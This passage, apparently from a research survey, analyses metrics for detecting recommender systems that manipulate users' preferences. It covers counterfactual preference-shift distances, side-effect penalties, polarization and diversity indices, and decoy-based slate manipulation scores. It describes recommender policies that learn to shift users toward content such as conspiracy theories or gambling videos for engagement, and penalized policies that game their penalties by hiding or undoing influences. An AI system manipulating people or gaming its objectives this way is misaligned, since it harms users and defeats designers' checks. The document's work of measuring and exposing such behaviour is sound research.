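The distance of −0.93 can be negative because D is the difference between two scores, without an absolute value, and so isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. D is negative when the chosen items suit the baseline preferences better than the present ones. Suppose a user has drifted from 130° to 100° while the policy still serves content at 130°. The item scores 0.87 against the user's present preferences and 1 against their earlier ones, so D is −0.13. With natural preferences at 80° as the baseline, D is +0.22 for the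 same item. The penalized policy has this pattern of signs, so it probably serves its users' former tastes while their preferences change a little.

Because values can be negative, those from different steps or users can also cancel out. A policy's total may be 0 because it changed nobody, or because it moved half its users away from their old tastes and neglected the new tastes of the rest.

Carroll and colleagues rank the policies by the sum of the three scores, which is 9.69 for the myopic policy, 6.33 for reinforcement learning and 16.05 for its penalized version. They calculate from these sums that reinforcement learning is 35 per cent worse than the myopic policy, and that the myopic policy is 40 per cent worse than penalized reinforcement learning. Percentages mean little for a quantity that can be negative. The sum also includes engagement, and equals three times the engagement minus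 the two distances. A policy that gains one point of engagement can therefore add three points of distance and keep the same rank. The distances are more useful than the sum for judging influence.

The penalized policy's high sum confirms only that the training worked, because that sum was the training objective. The evidence that the metric picks out undesirable shifts is that it matches the experimenters' impression of the preference plots, where reinforcement learning looks worst. The penalty reduced engagement by 2.21 points, which the experimenters describe as slight, but this is more than the 1.78 points that planning ahead had gained over the myopic policy.

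### Estimating a path that nobody took

A real platform does not observe its users' preferences or how those preferences would change under another recommender, so Carroll and colleagues estimate both in four steps from logged slates and choices.

1. A neural network reads a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. A choice model, which the experimenters assume they know, converts this distribution and the next slate into probabilities for each choice. Training adjusts the network until these match the choices that users actually made.
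3. To try out a new policy, the program draws a slate from it, draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the expected preferences at each later step.
4. For the natural baseline, a second network works backwards from a user's later choices to their initial preferences. A third then runs the user forward again from that point, this time with random slates.

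The backward step is needed because earlier policies have already shaped the users in any log, so a forecast that begins today would treat the damage so far as part of the baseline. This step is also the weakest part of the method. The network recovers only users' initial preferences, not the rest of their state of mind, and its counterfactual predictions were somewhat less accurate than its ordinary ones. Different preferences can also produce the same choices, which makes them impossible to distinguish with any amount of data. Neither this problem nor a moderately wrong choice model caused visible trouble in the experiments.

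The log consisted of 10,000 sessions of 10 steps each, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. In half of the sessions, the logging policy showed an even mixture of all content 80 per cent of the time, so the network was trained on plenty of behaviour under something close to the random baseline. The experimenters chose this mix to represent a platform that has run similar policies before. A platform whose logs contain only optimised feeds would face a harder problem.

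The next table compares the distances derived from the learned model's scores with the true distances. It covers policies trained on the simulated users and policies trained entirely inside the learned model.

| Policy | From initial: true | From initial: estimated | From natural: true | From natural: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, trained on users | 7.57 | 4.30 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
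| Penalized, trained on users | −0.93 | −0.15 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained in model | 7.64 | 7.29 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalized, trained in model | −0.13 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The estimates always place the unpenalized policy further from the baseline than its penalized counterpart, which is the comparison a designer most needs. The sizes of the estimated distances are much less reliable. For the reinforcement-learning policy trained on users, the estimated distance from natural preferences is less than half the true distance, and it is smaller than the true distance for the far milder myopic policy. A company that approved any policy with an estimated distance below a fixed limit, such as 4, would have approved the most manipulative policy in the experiment.

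### The random recommender as a stand-in for nature

Even with good estimates, the natural baseline depends on a random recommender being a fair substitute for no recommender. But a random recommender can also influence preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated 10 types of user and 10 types of article, with users becoming more interested in whatever they saw. The users' preferences drifted from their starting point even when the recommender chose at random. They drifted faster under accurate recommenders, which show people the same topics more often.

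In the circular world simulated by Carroll and colleagues, the random recommender has about as little influence on users as it could. Users exaggerate whatever dominates a slate, but this recommender always shows an even mixture of everything, so nothing dominates. Real slates hold perhaps ten items, and ten items drawn at random will over-represent something.

The results of a random recommender also depend on what the catalogue contains. In the running example, the user's interest in politics reaches 1.5 under the coin-toss recommender because half of the available slates contain politics. If nine in ten did, the "natural" user would reach 2.7, only 0.3 away from the result of showing nothing but politics. On a platform where creators have spent years producing whatever the old algorithm rewarded, random slates will still reflect much of that algorithm's influence.

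Random slates also probably don't resemble life without a recommender, because they take away most of the user's control over what they see, along with the recommender's. Without a recommender, people search, ask friends and follow particular authors. The ideal user with access to everything would soon find a small genre that suits them, but a random draw from a catalogue of millions would almost never include it.

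Research on side effects, meaning damage an AI system does while pursuing some other goal, has a related problem. Researchers often compare the system's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe, since a system driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it stops acting. Similarly, someone who uses a feed to stay in touch with a support group could be worse off with random content than with most policies one might test.

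Even a perfect baseline, one that showed exactly how a person would have developed without the recommender, would penalize learning that the person is glad of. Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection to the random-slate baseline in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They find the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift promising but the execution lacking, because some people want the change that a recommender brings about. Telling welcome shifts from unwelcome ones requires knowing people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out.

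If that person were on the circle, with mushrooms at 270° and his present tastes at 130°, the reinforcement-learning policy would move him to where he wants to be and receive the worst distance in the table. The penalized policy would leave him roughly where he is, which Ashton and Franklin also count as a bad outcome because it traps someone in preferences they would like to lose. The simulation can't represent this because each simulated user has a position on the circle but no opinion about it.

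Adding such opinions would help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users what effect an item is likely to have and ask for their consent, much as film classifications warn viewers. They concede that a recommender might then change users' meta-preferences, after which users would consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

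### Turning the metric into a penalty

As a diagnostic, a flawed baseline produces some false alarms for a person to sort out. As part of the training objective, it gives the policy a reason to exploit the flaws. The objective of Carroll and colleagues is engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Write r, r₀ and rₙ for the scores of the chosen items under present, initial and natural preferences. The objective then simplifies to

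(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)·r + ν₁·r₀ + ν₂·rₙ

The equal weights in the experiments correspond to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3, so two thirds of the reward comes from preferences that the user doesn't currently hold. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to more than 1, the weight on present preferences becomes negative, and the policy gets more reward when users like their choices less. This happens because the distance is defined without an absolute value, so a policy can keep gaining reward by pushing it below 0.

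Reimplementing the method from the paper's pseudocode would reward the policy for shifting people's preferences, because the pseudocode adds the distance to the reward. The stated objective subtracts the distance, and the results are consistent with subtraction.

The two baselines also encourage different kinds of bad behaviour, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated with simple agents in grid worlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a diner, and the agent's task is to reach a goal square. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating it, which would be an irreversible change, though not one the agent caused. A recommender penalized for distance from initial preferences has the same incentive. If a user takes up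 football because of a friend, the policy can reduce its penalty by hiding football until the interest fades. Carroll and colleagues recognize this danger and say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

Comparing with inaction removes this incentive, since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for deviating from the baseline as long as the vase stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Similarly, suppose a recommender's policy steers a user away from gambling videos that they would have slid into watching under random slates. The user then differs from the baseline in every later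 round, and the policy can stop the penalty by steering them back toward gambling videos.

One remedy is a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. It penalizes each change once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later. In a recommender, however, a one-off penalty for making a user more profitable may be outweighed by profit that recurs in every later round. Lindner and colleagues add that we often want an agent to undo its effects. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase, but a stepwise penalty gives it no reason to. They conclude that this kind of penalty needs some notion of which effects are good. The main attraction of safe shifts was that they avoided that judgment.

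Farquhar and colleagues use the counterfactual preferences to calculate the reward rather than to penalize distance. During training, they compute the reward as if the user had these baseline preferences, so the policy earns nothing by shifting the real ones. They tried three baselines: preferences frozen at their initial values, preferences under a random recommender, and a simple rule by which each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly. All three reduced drift by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, and the random recommender did slightly better than the others. Considerable drift remained because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, whether or not the policy is rewarded for it.

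### Whether earlier or later preferences should judge

Each score in the oracle results judges the same choices by the preferences of a different version of the user, and these versions disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this disagreement in general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model is a standard decision process in which the person's reward function can change, partly in response to what the system does. They assume that the system knows everything about how the person will change, so any remaining difficulty is about values rather than missing data. They compare eight ways of choosing which reward functions should count and find that each gets at least one case wrong.

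Present preferences are the usual choice, because training a recommender for long-run clicks means scoring each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure loses 100 points because Bob dislikes such content, but it also changes his preferences so that each later exposure gains 100. Over three or more rounds, the best policy is therefore to convert him.

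One reason to evaluate a system by people's final preferences is that people often understand their choices better in retrospect. But this standard also gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, because it can ignore every objection raised along the way provided the person approves at the end. Bob approves once he has been converted, and converting him is optimal under this standard even when there is only one round.

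Evaluating the system against Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts out as a believer, it requires the system to keep him believing and to pull him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this lock-in. The natural baseline, which is how his preferences would have changed without the system, works better here because in their model Bob loses his belief when left alone.

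Both baselines fail in a case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never acts on it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. His initial preferences favour the poet's life, and so do his natural ones, since he would have kept the ambition if left alone. A system guided by either would make him a poet and keep him at it while he rates every day at −10. The 2022 distance subtracts the baseline's score from the present one, so it would be negative on each of those days, and a designer looking for large positive values would see nothing wrong. The penalized policy's −0.93 is a much milder instance of the same problem.

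These cases give some support to the 2022 decision to add several scores together, since a policy that suits only one version of the user will usually do badly with another. But in a sum, a large gain for one version can offset a loss to another. Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter rule, under which a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, one then picks a policy for which any alternative that does better by some preferences does worse by others. The rule permits influence that all versions of a person would welcome, but there may be hardly any such influence, and in Bob's case only inaction passes.

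The test works no better for the users on the circle. Every preference there has an opposite 180° away, and an item that scores higher under one scores lower under the other by the same amount. If users can reach every point, a policy passes only if its chosen items have exactly the same average as those chosen under the random recommender. A practical version of the test would have to use fewer preferences, perhaps the initial, natural and final ones, and compare the tested policy with the random recommender under each. The 2022 results don't allow this because they leave out the random recommender's scores and all scores under final preferences, though both would be easy to compute in the same simulator. Someone would still have to decide which preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that the formal structure of a case can always settle that, because the same numbers can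 also fit a version of Bob's story in which most people would want the influence.

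## Polarization and diversity across the user population

The metrics so far follow each user separately and then average the results. Polarization and diversity metrics cover all the users together and measure whether they have split into camps or come to consume the same things. Many simulations report one of these metrics because filter bubbles and echo chambers, probably the best-known worries about recommenders, concern whole populations as well as individuals. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2013) treats the two as related, since both describe the distribution of attitudes across a population. That distribution doesn't show how each person came to hold their attitudes, so it is risky to use it to detect manipulation.

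### Five measures on ten users

Variance is the average squared distance of users' opinions from the mean opinion. If five of ten users have an opinion of −0.5 and the other five +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.25.

A bimodal distribution has two peaks. A common bimodality coefficient is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is and kurtosis measures how much of its variance comes from values far from the mean. The coefficient reaches its maximum of 1 when users hold exactly two opinions, and it is about 0.56 when opinions are spread evenly over a continuous range.

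The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that is high when a society consists of a few large groups, each united and far from the others:

ER = K · Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) · πⱼ · |yᵢ − yⱼ|, summing over all pairs of groups i and j

Here πᵢ is the share of users in group i, yᵢ is the group's opinion, and K is a scaling constant. With K = 1 and α = 0, the index is the average distance between the opinions of two randomly chosen users. A larger α, up to a limit of about 1.6, gives extra weight to large groups, on the assumption that people identify with others who share their view. With K = 1 and α = 1, two equal camps whose opinions are 1 apart each contribute 0.5² × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125, so the index is 0.25.

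The last two measures concern what people consume. Entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of all consumption that goes to item k. It is 0 if all consumption goes to one item, and it rises by 1 bit whenever the number of equally popular items doubles. The usual measure of similarity between two users is the Jaccard index, the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one has consumed. To compute these for the ten users, suppose each reads one article, and users with the same opinion read the same article.

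| Opinions of the ten users | Variance | Bimodality | Esteban–Ray (α = 1) | Entropy (bits) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at −0.5, five at +0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Two at each of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.32 | 0.11 |
| Nine at −0.5, one at +0.5 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| All ten at +0.8 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

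If the evenly spread users gather into two camps at −0.5 and +0.5, the variance halves because nobody is at the extremes any more. The Esteban–Ray index rises from 0.16 to 0.25 because the groups are larger, but with α below about 0.51 it would fall too.

The bimodality coefficient can't distinguish an even split from a lone dissenter, or moderate camps from extreme ones. Entropy and similarity don't depend on positions, so they stay the same when the two camps move from ±0.5 to ±1, even though the variance quadruples.

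### Nine meanings of polarization

*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of "polarization". They include the gap between the most extreme people, the number of groups, the distance between the groups' average views, the agreement within each group, and how equal the groups are in size. For any two of the nine, polarization can rise in one sense while staying the same or falling in the other.

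Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016), in *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, think bimodality is probably the most common measure in political research. It mixes several senses of polarization. They note that two authors can look at the same data and disagree about whether bimodality is rising. This could happen if two camps are moving apart while more people settle in the middle.

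The same researchers have reversed their interpretation of coverage, the share of the range of possible opinions that at least one person holds. In their 2016 paper, higher coverage means more polarization because a greater variety of views is at odds with convergence. In their 2017 paper, it means less polarization because a polarized society has little diversity of opinion. Both interpretations are sensible, so anyone using coverage to measure polarization in a simulation would need to specify which one they adopted.

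Measures based on groups also need a way to find the groups. The 2016 paper splits survey answers into groups wherever the histogram dips, and applies this method to Americans who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. In 1996 the share who chose "conservative" rose from 16.3 to 18.4 per cent and overtook "slightly conservative", at 16.7 per cent. This created a second peak, so the number of groups went from one to two. Bramson and colleagues attribute half of the rise to people moving from "extremely conservative". In a simulation, this method could therefore indicate new polarization because a few users had moved a step towards the centre.

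### Users who grow alike without changing their tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies the effects of training a recommender on choices that its earlier recommendations influenced. Each simulated community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive in every round. Each round, a user picks one item they haven't picked before, based on both how much they expect to like it and how high it appears in the list.

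The experimenters compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an "ideal" one that ranks items by how much the user would truly enjoy them. Of the four ordinary recommenders, one ranks items by popularity, one matches item attributes to the user, one follows the choices of the user's contacts, and one uses matrix factorization, which infers hidden tastes from patterns in everyone's choices. The experimenters trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, in one condition and retrained it every round for 90 rounds in the other. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

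One measure of homogenization pairs each user with the one the recommender treats as most similar, computes the pair's Jaccard index, and subtracts the index the same two users would have under the ideal recommender. Suppose two users have each consumed 90 items. If they have 30 in common, their index is 30/150 = 0.20. If they would have had 20 in common under the ideal recommender, that index is 20/160 = 0.125, and the difference is 0.075.

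When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more similar than they did under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With constant retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and this excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. With users paired at random instead, the popularity ranking had the largest effect on similarity and attribute matching the smallest. Users who got less utility had generally also become more like their nearest neighbour.

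Chaney and colleagues assume that users' tastes are fixed, as Coppolillo and colleagues did in their drift simulation, so the preference shift is exactly 0 for every user even as homogenization rises. Chaney and colleagues also say that homogenization is not inherently bad, since two people who love jazz should have some records in common. Subtracting the ideal level of homogenization accounts for this overlap, but that level can be calculated only in a simulation, where every user's true preferences are known.

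### Interests that run away by themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change but simulate only one user. They call the user's interests degenerate if the distance between those interests and their starting values grows without limit. This metric is a before-and-after distance, but the dynamics behind it also matter for populations.

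In each round the user sees five items and clicks each one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's current interest in the item. A click adds δ to that interest, and not clicking subtracts δ. The simulator draws each item's δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, and each initial interest from between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, 30 times each. Interests degenerated fastest under a recommender that always showed the items with the largest δ, and next fastest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly. They degenerated more slowly under two standard learning algorithms, which had to estimate those interests, and slowest under random recommendation.

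Interests degenerate even under random recommendation because of how the user model works. Once interest in an item with a positive δ rises above 0, clicks tend to outnumber refusals, so the interest tends to keep rising. Below 0 it tends to keep falling. (Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. By their own rule this can't be right for items with a negative δ, since a click makes those less appealing and pulls interest back towards 0.)

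A thousand copies of this user could all start with an interest of 0 in the same positive-δ item. If a recommender that picks items at random keeps showing them this item from time to time, about half will end up loving it and half hating it, and the variance across the population will grow without limit. Polarization is therefore not proof of steering, because the user model produces it even under random recommendations. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down this process, unless it limits how often each item appears. Over an unlimited run, that requires a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time.

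*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this model treats users and items as independent, which is inconsistent with how collaborative filtering works. The model also has only one user, so it can't show people becoming alike.

### More variety for each user, less for everyone together

Two recent simulations start from real consumption records and retrain the recommender on everyone's choices each month. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, models 2,191 Amazon customers buying from 1,561 product categories over 24 simulated months. For each purchase, a customer takes a recommended item with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses from a mixture of popular items, past favourites and unfamiliar ones.

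The paper measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are equal across items and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all of them. The coefficient measures individual diversity when computed on one customer's purchases and collective diversity when computed on everyone's. As η rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini fell by between 11 per cent (under the LightGCN recommender) and 35 per cent (under NeuMF), so individual purchases became more even. But collective diversity declined under most recommenders, by as much as 28 per cent for LightGCN. The average similarity between customers rose by up to 110 per cent under LightGCN but fell by up to 33 per cent under NeuMF.

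Each person's consumption can become more varied while the population's total consumption becomes less varied. If ten people each buy only their favourite product, and all ten favourites are different, each person's entropy is 0 and the entropy of the pooled purchases is 3.32 bits. If a recommender then gets everyone to divide their purchases equally among the same four bestsellers, each person's entropy rises to 2 bits and the pooled entropy falls to 2 bits.

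If everyone buys the same amount, pooled entropy equals the average individual entropy plus a term for how much people differ from the pool. In this example, average individual entropy rose by 2 bits, while the term for differences fell from 3.32 bits to zero. LightGCN behaved similarly, since it recommended only the 20 most popular items.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with eight recommenders, using data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. The results depended heavily on the dataset. On Amazon, a recommender called SpectralCF raised the collective Gini from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and similarity between customers more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, the collective Gini changed little, and similarity rose by 15 per cent at most.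 The most popular music there gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came from existing listeners.

The 2026 paper's main claim is that the gain in individual diversity is illusory. At any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity declines month after month on both datasets, and a higher adoption rate only raises the level from which it declines. But "illusory" seems too strong, because the monthly decline is a before-and-after comparison and so includes any change that would have happened without the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline for all adoption rates, and the rates they tested include 0, where nobody follows the recommender. Individual diversity therefore apparently declines even without recommendations, which is unsurprising when four fifths of the items users choose among are popular ones or past favourites. Comparing different adoption rates in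 the same month is closer to a counterfactual, and it shows that recommendations make individuals' consumption more even, most clearly on Last.fm.

The individual Gini is also a doubtful measure of variety because it covers only the items a person has consumed at least once. Someone who buys coffee eight times and tea twice has a Gini of 0.3, while someone who buys only coffee has a Gini of 0 and so looks more diverse. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and then tries ten new products once each goes from 0 to 0.41 and looks less diverse. This could account for part of the monthly decline, since the Gini of a customer who has bought everything just once starts at 0 and can only go up. Barlacchi and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that the apparent gain under SpectralCF on Last.fm reflects attention moving among items that listeners already knew rather than real exploration.

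### Complete steering can look like depolarization

Suppose a recommender pushes all ten users from the earlier example, five at −0.5 and five at +0.5, to +0.8. Half of them move by 1.3 and change sides, and the others move by 0.3. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0, and so does the Esteban–Ray index. An analyst who treats polarization as the sign of manipulation would therefore detect no manipulation.

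A counterfactual baseline doesn't help, because if the users would have stayed where they were under a random recommender, the policy scores as having removed all the polarization.

An analyst could detect this particular case from the mean, which rises from 0 to 0.8. But suppose the recommender instead moves the users at −0.5 to +0.5 and those at +0.5 to −0.5. Every user has moved by 1, yet the mean, the variance and all the other measures in the table are unchanged. These measures depend only on how many people hold each opinion or consume each item, regardless of who they are, so no formula of this kind could detect the swap. To detect it, the analyst has to track individual users, as the preference distances in the earlier sections do, despite their other faults.

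These metrics can just as easily produce false positives. Suppose ten people watch the same evening programme until each takes up a different hobby and watches videos about that instead. The entropy of their combined viewing rises from 0 to 3.32 bits, and their average similarity falls from 1 to 0. These figures would alarm a researcher worried about fragmentation and please one worried about homogenization, but they don't show whether anyone was manipulated. The hobbies might have come from friends, or from a recommender that the users had asked for ideas.

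Real opinion data have the same ambiguity. The 2016 paper by Bramson and colleagues includes American survey answers from 1972 to 2008 on whether women should have an equal role in business and government. On a seven-point scale where 1 means an equal role, the average answer moved from 3.92 to 1.98. Their measure of how similar the opinion groups were in size fell from 0.96 to 0.67. So opinion moved a long way while the country became less polarized on the question. The histograms would look the same whether good arguments or propaganda had changed people's minds.

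Polarization can be a reason to investigate. It becomes evidence of manipulation when combined with other findings, such as that a recommender polarizes users because doing so increases later clicks. Only tests on the policy can establish that cause. Low polarization is less informative, because a few users can be seriously harmed with little effect on a population-wide figure.

### When the population is the right thing to measure

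Population measures describe a social outcome, and sometimes people care about the outcome itself. According to Bramson and colleagues, Esteban and Ray wanted to identify conditions ripe for social unrest. If large, united and distant groups make unrest more likely, they do so however they formed. A recommender could help create such groups by showing people accurate news they had asked for. A government trying to keep the peace would then have reason for concern even without proof of manipulation.

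A seller whose product is not among the 20 that LightGCN recommends has a complaint even if every customer is delighted with those 20. The collective Gini is a reasonable measure of this concentration of demand, but the variance of customers' opinions is irrelevant to it. If the concern is that a whole society gets its information from the same few sources, the relevant measure is similarity between users, preferably adjusted, as in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, for the overlap that people's tastes would produce anyway.

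Opinions alone may not be enough to measure political polarization. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, defines polarization as a property of the relations between groups. He estimates both ideological polarization and affective polarization, which concerns how the groups feel about each other, for 92 countries. The simulated users in this section have interests or purchases but no feelings about one another. Every index in the table would therefore have the same value for two groups at −0.5 and +0.5 whether they liked or hated each other.

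## Gaps between what users click and what they value

Several metrics measure the gap between engagement and welfare. A recommender that gets better at finding what people want should increase both, so if clicks rise and welfare doesn't, manipulation is one possible cause. These metrics can detect influence that a before-and-after comparison of preferences would not detect, such as a page layout that gets a shopper to buy the worse of two kettles without lastingly changing their preferences.

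### Mirror's Manipulation Score

Mirror, the framework behind Preference Shift, has a separate metric for the order of items within a single slate. Zhu and colleagues build it from two quantities. The click-through rate (CTR) is the average probability of a click on the slate's items. The favourite click-through ratio (FCTR) is the share of clicks that go to the user's favourites, the K items that rank highest in the user's initial preferences. Writing c(x) for the probability that the user clicks item x on this slate of N items,

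CTR = Σ c(x) / N

FCTR = Σ c(x) over favourites / Σ c(x) over all items

If the click probabilities on a slate of five are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the CTR is 0.2. If the first two items are favourites, the FCTR is 0.7.

The Manipulation Score compares a ranking D with an "unbiased" ranking U of the same items, which puts them in order of the user's initial preferences:

Score = exp( max{(FCTR_U − FCTR_D) / (FCTR_U + FCTR_D), 0} + max{(CTR_D − CTR_U) / (CTR_U + CTR_D), 0} )

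The first term is positive if the tested ranking sends a smaller share of clicks to favourites than the unbiased ranking does, and the second is positive if it collects more clicks. The exponential only stretches the scale, which runs from 1 (no manipulation) to e² (about 7.39). If ties allow several unbiased rankings, the formula uses the lowest FCTR and the highest CTR among them, which keeps the score as low as possible.

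FCTR serves as the measure of welfare here. It assumes that people are better off when they click what they already liked.

### A ferry that sells bus tickets

Zhu and colleagues test the score using the decoy effect, which psychologists have observed in human choices. Adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular, even if hardly anyone wants the new option.

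Their simulated user chooses among forms of transport that differ in travel time and price. The paper only numbers the options, so the names below are added for readability. When the user sees one option alone, its appeal depends on time plus price. When the user sees several, each option's appeal depends on regret:

R(x) = Σ [ max(time of x − time of y, 0) + max(price of x − price of y, 0) ], summing over the other options y

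P(x) = exp(−R(x)) / ( exp(−1) + Σ exp(−R(y)) ), summing over all the options seen

The exp(−1) is for choosing nothing. The formulas give these probabilities:

| Option | Time | Price | Shown alone | Taxi and bus | Taxi, bus and ferry | Taxi, bus and train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.525 | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.247 |
| Bus | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.351 | 0.330 | 0.213 |
| Ferry | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.401 | | 0.181 | |
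| Train | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.513 | | | 0.317 |

The taxi is the user's favourite and beats the bus when only those two are on offer. The ferry is slower and dearer than the bus, so it adds nothing to the regret of taking the bus, which stays at 0.7. But it is cheaper than the taxi, so the taxi's regret rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and the bus overtakes it. Replacing the ferry with the train leaves the taxi ahead of the bus. (The train then becomes the most popular choice itself, because it is never far behind on either time or price. Even a slate without a decoy can draw this user away from the favourite.)

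The order of the slate matters because the user always looks at the first position, looks at the second with probability 0.8, and looks at the third with probability 0.6. The paper's formula for this step omits the probability of skipping a position. With that restored, three orders of the same slate compare as follows:

| Order | CTR | FCTR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, bus, ferry (unbiased) | 0.244 | 0.464 | 1 |
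| Bus, taxi, ferry | 0.246 | 0.328 | 1.19 |
| Bus, ferry, taxi | 0.251 | 0.218 | 1.46 |

Putting the bus and its decoy at the top raises clicks and sharply lowers the favourite ratio, as Zhu and colleagues also report. The score ranks the three orders sensibly, but almost all of the 1.46 comes from the fall in the favourite ratio, since clicks rise by only 3 per cent. That fall also exaggerates the harm, because FCTR counts a click on the second-best option as a complete miss, even though the bus's combined time and price is only 0.1 higher than the taxi's for this user. The average combined time and price of the user's choice rises from 1.02 to 1.08, while FCTR falls by more than half.

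The paper's printed definition of an unbiased ranking doesn't work for reimplementing the score. It requires click probabilities, calculated with the whole slate on display, to fall from the top of the slate to the bottom. All three orders meet this requirement, including the one that exploits the decoy, so all three would score 1. The paper also describes its unbiased policy as ranking items by initial preference, and that definition does work.

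In the full experiment, Zhu and colleagues generated 100 groups of options like these and trained two recommenders on the resulting clicks. DeepFM scores each item separately, while SetRank takes the whole slate as input before ordering it, so it can learn that a bus gets more clicks next to a ferry. When all the training data came from a policy that placed decoys deliberately, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM but a lower favourite ratio.

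### The slate experiment on search data

The next experiment replaces the transport user with a neural network trained to imitate clicks in web search logs. The network processes each page from top to bottom, so results near the top affect the chance of a click further down. Zhu and colleagues used 35,000 queries with ten candidate results each. For each page, the program drew five of the ten at random and a recommender ordered them.

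The two extremes were an unbiased policy, which ranked results by initial preference, and a greedy policy, which tried every possible order (120 for a page of five) and chose the one with the highest expected clicks. Three recommenders, DeepFM, SetRank and LambdaFM, learned from an equal mixture of data from both policies. LambdaFM has the same design as DeepFM but is trained on pairs of items to predict which should rank higher. The last two columns, calculated from the reported averages, give each change from the unbiased ranking as a percentage of the greedy ranking's change.

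| Ranking | CTR | FCTR | Score | Gain in clicks, % of greedy | Loss of favourites, % of greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 | 14 | 32 |
| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 | 14 | 41 |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 | 19 | 38 |
| Greedy | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 | 100 | 100 |

Order alone can matter a great deal for this simulated user. The greedy ranking gets 18 per cent more clicks from the same results, but the share of clicks going to favourites drops from 84 to 55 per cent. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a contrast effect. The network scored both the user's favourite and a middling result lower when the favourite came first, and higher when the middling result came first.

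The learned recommenders lose at least a third as many favourites as the greedy ranking does, but gain less than a fifth as many clicks. These two shares should be closer if the recommenders had learned to exploit the contrast effect well. Imprecise ranking may instead explain much of their loss of favourites.

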